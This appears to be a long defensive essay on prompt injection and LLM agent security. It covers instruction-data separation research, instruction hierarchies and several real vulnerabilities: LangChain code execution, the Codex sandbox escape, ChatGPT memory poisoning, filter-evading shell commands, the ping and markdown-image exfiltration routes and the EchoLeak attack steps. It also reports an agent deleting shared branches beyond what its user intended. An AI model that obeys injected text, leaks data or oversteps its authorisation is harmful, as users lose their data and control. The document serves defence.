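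Spotlighting, the family of techniques in Hines and colleagues' paper, includes marks that are harder to forge. Datamarking puts a special marker between all the words of the untrusted text. The software can choose a new marker for each request. If the marker is five characters drawn from a set of 50, an attacker has one chance in about 312 million of guessing it. Encoding converts the whole document into a form such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits that capable models can decode. ROT13, which swaps each letter for the one 13 places along, is a poor choice because an attacker can send text that becomes a plain English instruction when the software encodes it.

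In Microsoft's 2024 tests, datamarking, a form of spotlighting, cut successful attacks on GPT-3.5 from about half to 3%, but those attacks were simple and fixed, and adaptive attackers later broke spotlighting in most cases. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a reason. It found that inserted markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of familiar trigger phrases, which disrupted known attacks more than it taught the model to respect a boundary between instructions and data. Even a mark that attackers cannot forge is only more text in the sequence, and the model may ignore it.

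### Measuring separation, and building it into the model

To find out how well models keep instructions and data apart, researchers first needed a definition. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model $g$ as a function of two arguments, an instruction $s$ and data $d$. They add a short request $x$, the probe, to one or the other and compare the outputs:

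$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between two output distributions, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many examples. A model that only joins its two arguments behaves the same in both cases, so it scores zero.

The team looked for a word that would show whether the model had carried out an inserted request, or probe. In one task, the model is asked for the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the paragraph ends with a probe asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the probe instead of analysing it. The practical score covers only the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, and measures how often the word is absent when the probe is in the data.

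Nine models of that time scored between 13% and 73%, with GPT-4 at 21%. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95%, but it still carried out hundreds of probes, and it had also helped to write the test. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but reduced the share of probes they answered in the instructions from 68% to 50%. Later models may avoid that trade-off. For any model, though, the score is an average over harmless probes, so even a very high score doesn't bound what an attacker can achieve by searching for inputs that work.

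Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to give the model something closer to a non-executable region. Their method, ASIDE, splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The word "send" then has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. The software applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so nothing an attacker writes can undo it.

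A simple classifier could then tell data from instructions with 100% accuracy from the first layer of the model onward. Separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points. Without any training against attacks, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. When the team gave injected text the ordinary embeddings, the model followed it almost twice as often, which shows that the marks were responsible.

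But the model sometimes followed the injection even with a perfect label, which suggests that a missing label isn't the whole problem. A processor's circuitry prevents bytes in a non-executable region from running, whereas in ASIDE the label's effect depends on the trained weights. The experiments used small models on single exchanges, with every text's role fixed in advance, so they don't show how effective the method could be in combination with other training.

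### Training a model to rank its sources

Makers of commercial models rely heavily on an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, observed that models treated every instruction as if it ran in kernel mode, with full privileges. It proposed training them to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict, ranking the developer's instructions above the user's and text from tools last. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises a model more during training for violations near the top of the hierarchy.

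The names recall an operating system, but a kernel's code refuses a forbidden request, whereas a trained hierarchy only makes the wrong response less likely. Christodorescu and colleagues ask how useful memory protection would be if marking a region as non-executable worked only with some probability. A hierarchy for settling conflicts also helps less when instructions don't obviously conflict. If Dana says "deal with the supplier's message" and the message contains a request for the price list, nothing she said forbids sending it.

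Training also makes the labels a target. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a model gives more influence to any text that carries a privileged label, so attackers forge the markers that separate system, user and tool text. Ordinary software can strip forged markers, but style is harder to remove. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which text written in the style of a model's private reasoning gained the influence of that reasoning. The models were inferring the source of the text partly from its style, and rewording the text to remove that style without changing its meaning cut average attack success from 61% to 10%.

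### Falling attack rates, and people who are fooled too

Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but he still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. He reports a public challenge in which people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to extract a secret, and a commissioned test of Anthropic's newer models in which none of 720 attempts succeeded.

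Falling rates are consistent with the NCSC's argument that some attacks will still work despite defences, but they weaken its practical force. At some point the remaining risk drops below others that companies accept every day, and the argument doesn't establish where that point is. Judging that requires testing defences against attackers who adapt, rather than counting failed emails.

People fall for tricks too. In an experiment that Anthropic published, 1,053 paid testers reviewed a coding agent's permission requests, and only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command slipped in among them. This is a good reason not to replace a model's judgement with a tired person clicking "OK", but it doesn't make the model safe as the only control. Companies don't usually rely on one clerk either, so they set spending limits and require second signatures. Relying on a model alone carries a further risk,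 because wording that tricks it may work on every copy, whereas another clerk may catch a trick that fooled the first.

### Has anyone proved it?

Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, claim to have proved that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process trusted and untrusted text together. Part of their proof concerns guessing the source of a piece of text from its internal representation. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

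$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Any overlap means some errors. A common word has the same embedding whoever wrote it, so at that level overlap is certain. Once the model has mixed in context, however, Pant and colleagues have to assume that the overlap remains, and ASIDE removes it at the embedding level by design.

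The theorem shows that no one can guarantee that a model's tool calls and refusals depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how it is encoded. This property is also different from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every injected instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. The theorem does not cover systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorises tool calls, or models whose structure blocks untrusted text from the computations that control actions.

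*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* only conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues note that experiments can never prove such a defence impossible. David C's "good chance" is about as strong a claim as this evidence supports.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests the confused deputy as a comparison instead of SQL injection. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells it. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote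 it. The user had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission to carry out the user's request.

A programmer can fix this by making the compiler open the debugging file with the user's permissions instead of its own. The same fix works for some agents. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to show all salaries. If the query runs with the employee's permissions, the database rejects it.

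It doesn't work for Dana's assistant, which already acts with Dana's permissions, and Dana may send the price list to anyone. The software would have to distinguish a call prompted by the supplier's message from one prompted by Dana. A tool call doesn't record its source, because the model computes the call from everything in the context window. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the classic deputy, which is confused about whom it is serving, from an agent, which is confused about what that person intended.

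This is what David C means by an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix the compiler but have no equivalent fix for the model. He therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, that anyone whose text reaches the model can use its tools directly, and to limit those tools in ordinary code.

### Cases that test the definition

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses as its main example a recruiter who asks a model to summarise a candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The candidate's CV contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to recommend them. This is an indirect prompt injection even though no tool is involved, because the candidate has changed what the recruiter's model does. It would still be one if the text were visible. A sentence such as "I would be your best hire this year" is not an injection, because it is a claim for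 the reader to evaluate, even if the model evaluates it badly.

Documentation is harder to classify because an agent that reads how to use an API (the set of commands one program offers to others) ought to follow those instructions. *PISanitizer* (2025) tested a tool that strips instructions from incoming text and found that 11 of the 13 cases it examined contained harmless instructions that the task needed. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose documentation includes an instruction to download some model files before running the tests. An honest package might include the same instruction, and only the author and the contents of the download would be different.

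Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish an injection from a legitimate change of plan by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes. They compare the problem to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and executes new code. Web pages do this constantly, and browsers restrict scripts by rule rather than trying to judge whether each one is malicious. Content Security Policy, a list set by the site's owner, determines which scripts may load. The same-origin policy limits which data they can reach, sandboxed frames isolate third-party content, and subresource integrity checks that a script hasn't changed since the owner approved it.

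The comparison with browser scripts suggests letting new instructions in with limited authority, which is a better goal than never following instructions in data. But agents lack some of the safeguards that browsers have. A script usually comes from an explicit web address, while a sentence in the context window may have passed through several documents and summaries. A browser can put a script in a separate frame, but a model cannot isolate text this way inside its context window. A site owner can decide in advance what a page may load, but nobody has done this for the agent, because users often expect it to work out the details of a task from what it finds.

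False data can do harm without any instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If that statement is false, even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop the attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would count such attacks as prompt injection. The narrower definition excludes them, which has the advantage of making clear that they need a different defence.

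Their experiment gives less clear evidence than their example. They told an assistant only to summarise some mail, then varied one clause in an email, which either falsely claimed that an automatic reply had already been authorised or merely said that one would be fine. A standard Llama model sent the reply 54% of the time with the false claim and 50% without it. A version trained to resist injections did worse, replying 88% and 85% of the time. The false claim made little difference, and the larger failure was that both models often replied when they had been asked only for a summary.

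Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed rule can solve the problem, because an agent that rejects every claim of approval will reject true ones and an agent that accepts every claim will accept forgeries. This holds when the agent can't check the claim. For refunds, a company can have the agent consult the expense system and ignore any approval claimed in the email. But the agent may have no record to check for a claim such as "an important client has been waiting since Monday".

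In August 2026 Willison described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running with its auto mode safeguards. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran a program that used `base64`, a standard Python module. `base64` loads another module, `struct`, but Python loaded a file named `struct.py` from the archive instead of the real module and ran the attacker's code in it.

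Willison first filed this under prompt injection. Three days later he agreed with a reader that it didn't fit, because the agent had not followed any planted instruction, and he called it a "confused environment attack". Data became instructions through Python's rules for finding modules, not in the model, so a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could have made the same mistake. The agent was still a confused deputy, since someone with no access to the developer's machine got code to run there with the agent's permissions.

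## Model output as untrusted input

If text from an untrusted source can change what a model does, it can also change what the model writes. Other software should therefore treat the model's output like any other untrusted input.

Because a model computes its output from the whole context window, anyone who can influence the input can influence the output. If $t(x)$ is the level of trust in a text $x$, and $C$ is the set of texts in the context window, then the output $y$ deserves at most

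$$t(y) \le \min_{x \in C} t(x)$$

Once Dana's assistant has read a supplier's email, its next output deserves no more trust than that email, even though the context window also contains Dana's request and the company's standing instructions. The same limit applies to a summary of the email and to anything a later call computes from that summary.

This rule is pessimistic, since most emails contain no attack, but the software needs it because model output carries no record of its sources. The rule sets only an upper limit on trust, because output can be wrong even when every text in the context window is trustworthy.

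OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, calls breaking this rule improper output handling. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares passing on unchecked output to giving users indirect access to additional functions of the system, and advises developers to treat the model like any other user. That standard is right for a public chatbot. For Dana's assistant, "user" has to mean the stranger who wrote to her, because treating the model like Dana would give it too much trust.

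### Where output does harm

Whether text is dangerous depends on the program that receives it. A semicolon is punctuation in an email, but in a shell (the program that runs typed commands) it ends one command and starts another. One filter placed directly after the model therefore can't make output safe for every purpose, and each destination needs its own check.

| Destination | What can go wrong | Check |
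| --- | --- | --- |
| Shell | text meant as a file name starts a second command | start one permitted program directly, with a fixed form of arguments and no shell |
| Code interpreter | the interpreter runs whatever code the output contains | accept only the small language the task needs, or run the code in a sandbox |
| SQL database | output changes the meaning of a query | fix the query in advance and pass the output as a parameter |
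| HTML or Markdown | the reader's browser runs a script or fetches an image | encode the output for the place where it will appear |
| File path | `../` leads out of the intended folder | work out the real location, then check that it is inside the folder |
| URL | fetching the address leaks data or reaches an internal server | compare the host with a list of permitted ones before any fetch |
| Configuration | output changes the limits on later output | take limits only from the user or an administrator |
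| Long-term memory | later sessions receive a stranger's text as the user's own | store the source with each entry and keep its level of trust |

Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning. In HTML, `<` becomes `&lt;`, so the browser displays a script as text instead of running it. OWASP also recommends a strict Content Security Policy in case the encoding misses something.

OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation involving model output, but these only help when the developer has written the query and the model supplies a value, such as a customer's name. When a tool lets staff ask a database questions in plain English, the model writes the query itself. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks such a tool to delete every table. Protection then has to come from the database account, which should have no permission to delete anything.

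Chat programs that support Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, usually fetch images automatically from the addresses in the text. If an image's address points to the attacker's server and ends with a line from Dana's price list, the request for the image sends that line to the attacker without Dana clicking anything.

### Arithmetic that ran as a program

LangChain is a library for building software around language models. One of its components, LLMMathChain, answered arithmetic questions by having the model translate them into Python code. It then passed the code to `exec`, a function that runs any code it receives.

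A user could therefore get LangChain to run code that had nothing to do with arithmetic. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* gives a prompt to import Python's operating-system module, list the files in the current folder and then add 1 and 1. The model wrote the code and LangChain ran all of it. The proof of concept in Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package, versions [,0.0.142)* (2023) targeted the application's secret OpenAI key. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, covers LangChain versions up to 0.0.131.

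The design error was using a Python interpreter to evaluate arithmetic. Python can also delete files and open network connections. Arithmetic needs only numbers, brackets and a few operators, so a short parser can handle it and reject everything else, whatever the prompt contained.

GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) describes the same pattern in two other LangChain functions, one of them also for mathematical prompts, which allowed arbitrary code execution. According to Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, developers discussed a restricted version of Python, a smaller container and WebAssembly, which can run code in isolation. These measures limit what hostile code can reach and suit tasks that need a programming language, but arithmetic doesn't need one.

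### A sandbox whose boundary the model could move

OpenAI's Codex CLI is a coding agent that runs on the developer's own computer. It runs commands in a sandbox that should allow writing only within the folder where the developer started the session. When the model requests a command, it can specify the working directory, which is the folder the command runs in.

NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat the model's choice of working directory as the root of the writable area. If a developer started Codex in a project folder, a prompt injection in a source file could lead the model to name the developer's home folder as the working directory. The sandbox would then allow writing anywhere in the home folder that the Codex process had permission to write.

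The software used the working directory both as the place to run a command and as the boundary of the sandbox. A model may reasonably supply the directory as part of a request to run a command, but the sandbox boundary was part of the security policy. An operating system avoids this confusion by letting only the kernel change the page table, so a program can request memory but can't redefine its own limits.

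Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session. It also canonicalises the path, resolving shortcuts such as `..` to a real location before checking it. GitHub rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. The sandbox's separate block on network access still held, so an attacker could damage files but could not use the sandboxed commands to send them over the network.

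### Output that returned as a memory

ChatGPT can save notes about a user, and the software adds them to the context window of later conversations. Johann Rehberger used this feature for the attack he named SpAIware. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, an article on his blog, describes how it worked in the macOS app:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a website or document that contains a prompt injection.
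2. The model outputs a call to the memory tool, and the software saves the attacker's instructions as a memory.
3. The user starts a new conversation. The software loads the memory into the context window, although the malicious page is no longer there.
4. The model follows the saved instructions and adds an invisible image to its replies, with the conversation written into the image's address. The app fetches the image and so sends the conversation to the attacker.

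OpenAI already had a check for the last step. Since December 2023, its web application had used a service called `url_safe` to check whether an address was safe to display. But the app on the user's device had to call the service, so developers could leave the call out of any new app. The iOS app lacked the check, and the Android and macOS apps later shipped without it too.

The memory had no equivalent check. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he showed that conversations could be stolen continuously. OpenAI's September fix to the app stopped images from carrying data out, but websites could still write to the memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* later showed that instructions in a shared file could enter ChatGPT's memory and leak data each time the user asked a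 question. Tenable's *HackedGPT* also reports ways to extract private information from users' saved memories.

Under the trust rule, a memory written after reading a stranger's website deserves no more trust than the website. ChatGPT stored such a memory and reloaded it as information about the user, which gave it more trust without any check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies this as tampering with the trusted computing base, since the system would presumably treat memories as a reliable record of the user's preferences.

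The software could show the user the exact text before saving it to memory, or block saving while untrusted text is in the context window. Blocking is safer, but it prevents the assistant from remembering things from web pages, which people want it to do. Storing the source with each entry keeps that function, provided the software still treats entries from web pages as untrusted when it reloads them.

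### Why lists of forbidden commands fail

MS-Agent, an open-source agent framework from ModelScope, includes a tool that runs shell commands. The `check_safe()` function compares each command with a list of forbidden patterns before the shell receives it. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes how an attacker can get past the list, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-2256. The tool has six layers of validation by SecurityWeek's count, but they didn't prevent the attack.

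The filter can miss a forbidden command because the shell interprets many different strings as the same command. Suppose the list forbids `rm`, the command that deletes files. The shell discards empty quotation marks, so it runs `r''m` as `rm`, but a filter looking for the two letters side by side does not match it. An attacker can also encode a command and have the shell decode it. To catch every version, the filter would have to work out what the shell will do with any possible text, which amounts to reimplementing the shell.

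Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults points to the opposite design, a list of what is permitted. CERT/CC recommends strict lists of this kind together with stronger isolation. Isolation matters because a list of permitted program names can also be too broad.

Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but `ping` was on its list of commands that could run without approval. `ping` tests whether another computer is reachable. It first looks up the computer's address, and for a name in an attacker's domain, the lookup reaches a server that the attacker controls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which an injection in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into such a name, which it then passed to `ping` as an argument.

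The coding tool Cursor had a related flaw, CVE-2026-22708. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains that an attacker could alter the environment in which commands ran, so that an allowlisted command such as `git branch` delivered the attacker's code. The allowlist made the attack easier because Cursor approved that command automatically. A useful allowlist therefore has to cover the program, its arguments and the settings it reads.

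### Package names that models invent

Model output can help an attacker who has never put anything in the model's context window. Programmers build software using packages of code that other people have published, mostly on PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload to either registry. Models sometimes write code that needs a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can look for package names that models tend to invent, register one and upload malicious code under it. A developer who follows the model's suggestion then installs that code.

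In slopsquatting, an attacker publishes a malicious package under a name that a model has invented. Seth Larson suggested the term in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). To measure how often models invent package names, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

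An attacker needs package names that a model invents repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. Many of the errors are therefore predictable, and an attacker can find them by asking the same model the same kind of question.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The best commercial model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best commercial results had hardly changed in two years. The one open model tested had a rate of 4.8%, a much larger improvement over the open models in the earlier study. The comparison is rough, because Spracklen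 and colleagues also asked models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov took names only from the generated answers.

The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so one malicious package could affect users of several companies' products. Few people seem to have exploited this so far. People registered packages under 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders.

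Churilov also accidentally published the list of names that all five models suggested. Publication had no detectable effect on registrations, though the study was too small to detect anything less than a rise from 1% to about 10%. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

Smaller models still invent package names much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight small open models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt, reduced this to 11.5%.

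Checking that a package exists before installing it catches a harmless mistake but not an attack, because the attacker has made sure that the package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names that small local models invented were already on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A better check is to install only package versions that someone at the company has reviewed.

### Code that works and is insecure

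Generated code can contain a vulnerability even if every package it uses is genuine. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, derived 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it is secure.

Six leading coding agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, which did best on security, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%, so about two thirds or more of its working solutions failed a security test. A company that accepts code when the functional tests pass would have accepted all of these insecure solutions.

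Other measurements give very different rates:

| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, six leading agents | 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks both working and secure |
| *Broken by Default* (2026), seven older or smaller models with 500 prompts each | 48.4% to 62.4% of outputs vulnerable |
| Schreiber and Tippe's scan of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, as *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports it | 12.1% of files with at least one detectable weakness |

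These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The benchmark takes all its tasks from places where a vulnerability once occurred, and tests for known weaknesses. Much of the code on GitHub does nothing security-sensitive, and a scan can miss weaknesses. None of the three rates is the probability that the next function a model writes will be insecure. They also don't show that people would do better, since the benchmark's vulnerabilities come from real software.

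Encoding and schemas cannot fix a missing permission check in a generated program. Generated code is best compared to code from an unknown outside contributor, which a project would review and test before using. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that developers often skip review and rate generated code as more secure than code written by people, despite evidence to the contrary.

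### What a schema can and cannot guarantee

Many developers require structured output, which must fit a formal description of the permitted fields and values, called a schema. Software can enforce the schema during generation. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and samples from the rest. The output is then always valid in form, whatever the context window contains.

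Suppose Dana's company adds a payment tool whose schema requires an eight-digit account number, a positive amount below £5,000 and the currency code GBP. An attacker sends an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and the model outputs a payment of £1,840 to the attacker's account. The payment passes every schema check, because the account number has eight digits, the amount is within the limit and the currency is GBP, so the money goes to the attacker.

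*PackMonitor* (2026) applies the same kind of constraint to package names, allowing a model to generate only names of packages that exist. This can eliminate invented names, but a real name may still belong to the wrong package or a malicious one.

Checking the meaning of a model's output requires information that the attacker can't influence. If the output is a payment request based on an email, ordinary code can compare the account with the one on file for the supplier, and the amount with an approved invoice. If the account is new, someone can call the supplier on a number from the company's records, not the number in the email.

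A schema protects more when it allows only a few values. If the assistant may label an email only as "invoice", "delivery", "complaint" or "other", an attacker can cause at most four outcomes. The designer can consider all four in advance and accept that the worst result is a misfiled email. Adding a free-text "reason" field removes that assurance, because the field can contain another injection, and a second model may read it.

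Some requests contain too little information for a meaningful check. An agent that operates a browser may output only a click at a screen position, and a rule about positions can't distinguish opening a message from deleting it. Christodorescu and colleagues call this a semantic gap, and they describe a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, which reveal what the click would do. Someone still has to write the right rule, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy captures what the user wanted.

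### What checking costs

Checking a model's output often takes less effort than doing the work. Where it takes about as much, people might as well do the work themselves. Writing a good reply to a supplier may take Dana ten minutes, but a computer can compare the recipient's address with the message she is answering in far less than a second, without her attention. A draft that only Dana will read just needs to be encoded for display on the screen.

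Checks can also be selective. *Names Can Hurt* reports that its detector for invented packages seldom triggers on routine programming tasks, because models rarely invent packages there. When it finds one, the software can ask the model again or try a different model. Using both methods, the software produced code free of invented packages for 76% of 300 prompts, some of which were written to induce the models to invent one.

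The objection is strongest for code and for open-ended tasks. The hidden tests in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* could find vulnerabilities because the researchers knew in advance which ones to look for, but a reviewer of new code doesn't know this. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent with more access can do its task better, so restrictions make it less useful even when nobody attacks. A company should subtract review time from the time a model saves. If checking the output takes as long as doing the job, and a mistake would be irreversible, the company has little to gain from using a model.

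## What the model may read and do

A company has less output to check if the model can request fewer things. For an ordinary program, someone can set the permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, which is built for a fixed purpose. The developer picks its permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed purpose, so the permissions it needs depend on what the user asks it to do. The user's password doesn't determine those permissions, because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take.

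### Two requests about issue 745

GitLab is a service where programmers store code and discuss it in numbered threads called issues. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open the page for issue 745 and write in its comment box. It cannot access anything else in GitLab or in the user's logged-in browser session.

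The user then asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent still needs to read the page but no longer needs to comment on it, so the software should withdraw that permission. If the software only ever adds permissions, an instruction hidden in the issue could make the agent post in the user's name during a task that only requires reading.

The second request is harder to authorise because the agent's context window now includes the issue page, which may contain text from anyone who can comment there. When the first request arrived, the window held only the user's words and the standing instructions. If a model works out the new permissions from the whole context window, a comment claiming that every summary must cover the private security tracker could widen them.

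The software can clear the context window and start again from the new request alone. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned, and a request to "summarise it" no longer refers to anything. Keeping the user's messages while leaving out fetched text would restore the reference. But if issue 745 depends on another issue that a good summary should cover, the agent would not know, because only the untrusted page mentions the other issue. Letting the agent follow the link is fairly safe if the agent cannot write anywhere. If it can comment, it might copy a confidential issue into a public one.

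Whether an assistant may send a reply depends on what the user delegated. An email from someone else doesn't contain that information, so inspecting it more closely doesn't show what the user authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 emails, some of which falsely claimed that the user had approved an action. They measured how often a detector ranked a random email with such a claim above a random neutral one, where guessing gives 50%. The detectors scored 43% and 59%.

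A user's instructions can also leave unclear what the model may do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an engineer who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a piece of code). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, when the engineer may have meant only local copies. Anthropic's automated check treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Even so, it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went too far, though this percentage is rough because the sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to, taking an earlier remark as consent.

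### Anything the model reads can come out again

Letting a model read a text in effect lets it disclose that text. The model can copy, translate or paraphrase anything in its context window, and an instruction to keep something confidential can't reliably prevent this because the instruction is just more text in the same window. The software therefore has to check access before it retrieves a document.

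Suppose Dana's company runs its document search from an account that can open everything, including the salary file, and instructs the model to tell employees only what they may know. If Dana asks how pay differs between departments, the salaries stay private only if the model follows that instruction. A filter on the answer won't help much, because "the three best-paid people are in sales" reveals salary information without necessarily matching any line in the file. If the search runs with Dana's permissions instead, the salary file never reaches the model. In a group chat, the software should retrieve only what every member may read, since they will all see the answer.

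The same reasoning applies to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. A database password in it is available to anyone who can get the model to repeat it. The model doesn't need the password to request a database search, because the agent software can add the password after the model produces the tool call. Similarly, a discount limit that customers mustn't know belongs in the pricing code rather than the system prompt.

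Checking Dana's permissions doesn't protect her from prompt injection. She is allowed to read the price list, so the assistant can retrieve it for her, and injected instructions in a stranger's email can exploit that access. The remaining protection has to come from limiting how permissions combine.

### Privileges that drop, and the lethal trifecta

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If the context window $C$ contains text by several people, the agent keeps only the permissions that all of them share with the user:

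$$P(C) = P_{\text{user}} \cap \bigcap_{x \in C} P_{\text{author}(x)}$$

A supplier can't search the company's documents or send mail as Dana, so after reading a supplier's message the assistant can't either. This stops the theft of the price list, but it also stops the assistant from doing the job Dana wanted done, because it has to look up the delivery schedule after reading the question. The company could fix this by giving suppliers a way to look up their own delivery dates, which the assistant could then use.

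Taking away the assistant's right to open the price list achieves nothing if the assistant opened the list before it read the supplier's message. The software would also have to remove from the context window everything that the supplier may not read.

The second rule needs no record of who wrote what. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. Dana's assistant has them all, and its inbox alone supplies the private data and the untrusted content. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

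A developer can check a list of tools against the trifecta in minutes, but a single tool may combine all three elements. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issues filed by an attacker, read private projects, and publish proposed code changes containing the private data. Outside communication is also easy to overlook, since loading an image or displaying a link is enough.

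### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When someone asks it a question, it retrieves relevant passages from their mailbox, files, internal websites and chats, and adds them to the context window. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how his team at Aim Labs found a way to steal that material by sending one email:

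1. The attacker writes the email as if its instructions were meant for the employee who receives it, and never mentions AI. Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The email is long and repeats the same instructions under many headings, such as a guide to leave of absence or to common HR questions. This makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it when the employee asks about any of those topics.
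3. The employee asks such a question, and the attacker's text enters the context window along with internal documents and the earlier conversation.
4. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information it has, and puts it into a web address. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites from its answers, but the attack uses a form of Markdown that gives the address on a separate line, and the filter misses it.
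5. The model presents the address as an image, so the employee's browser tries to fetch it without a click. The page's Content Security Policy allows images only from listed domains. One of them belongs to Microsoft Teams and hosts a service that fetches any address it receives. That service passes the request, including the stolen information, to the attacker's server.

The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and this kept Copilot from citing it. "Zero-click" means the victim did not have to open a link or a file, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. Anything in the context window could leak, including data Copilot had loaded at the start of the conversation.

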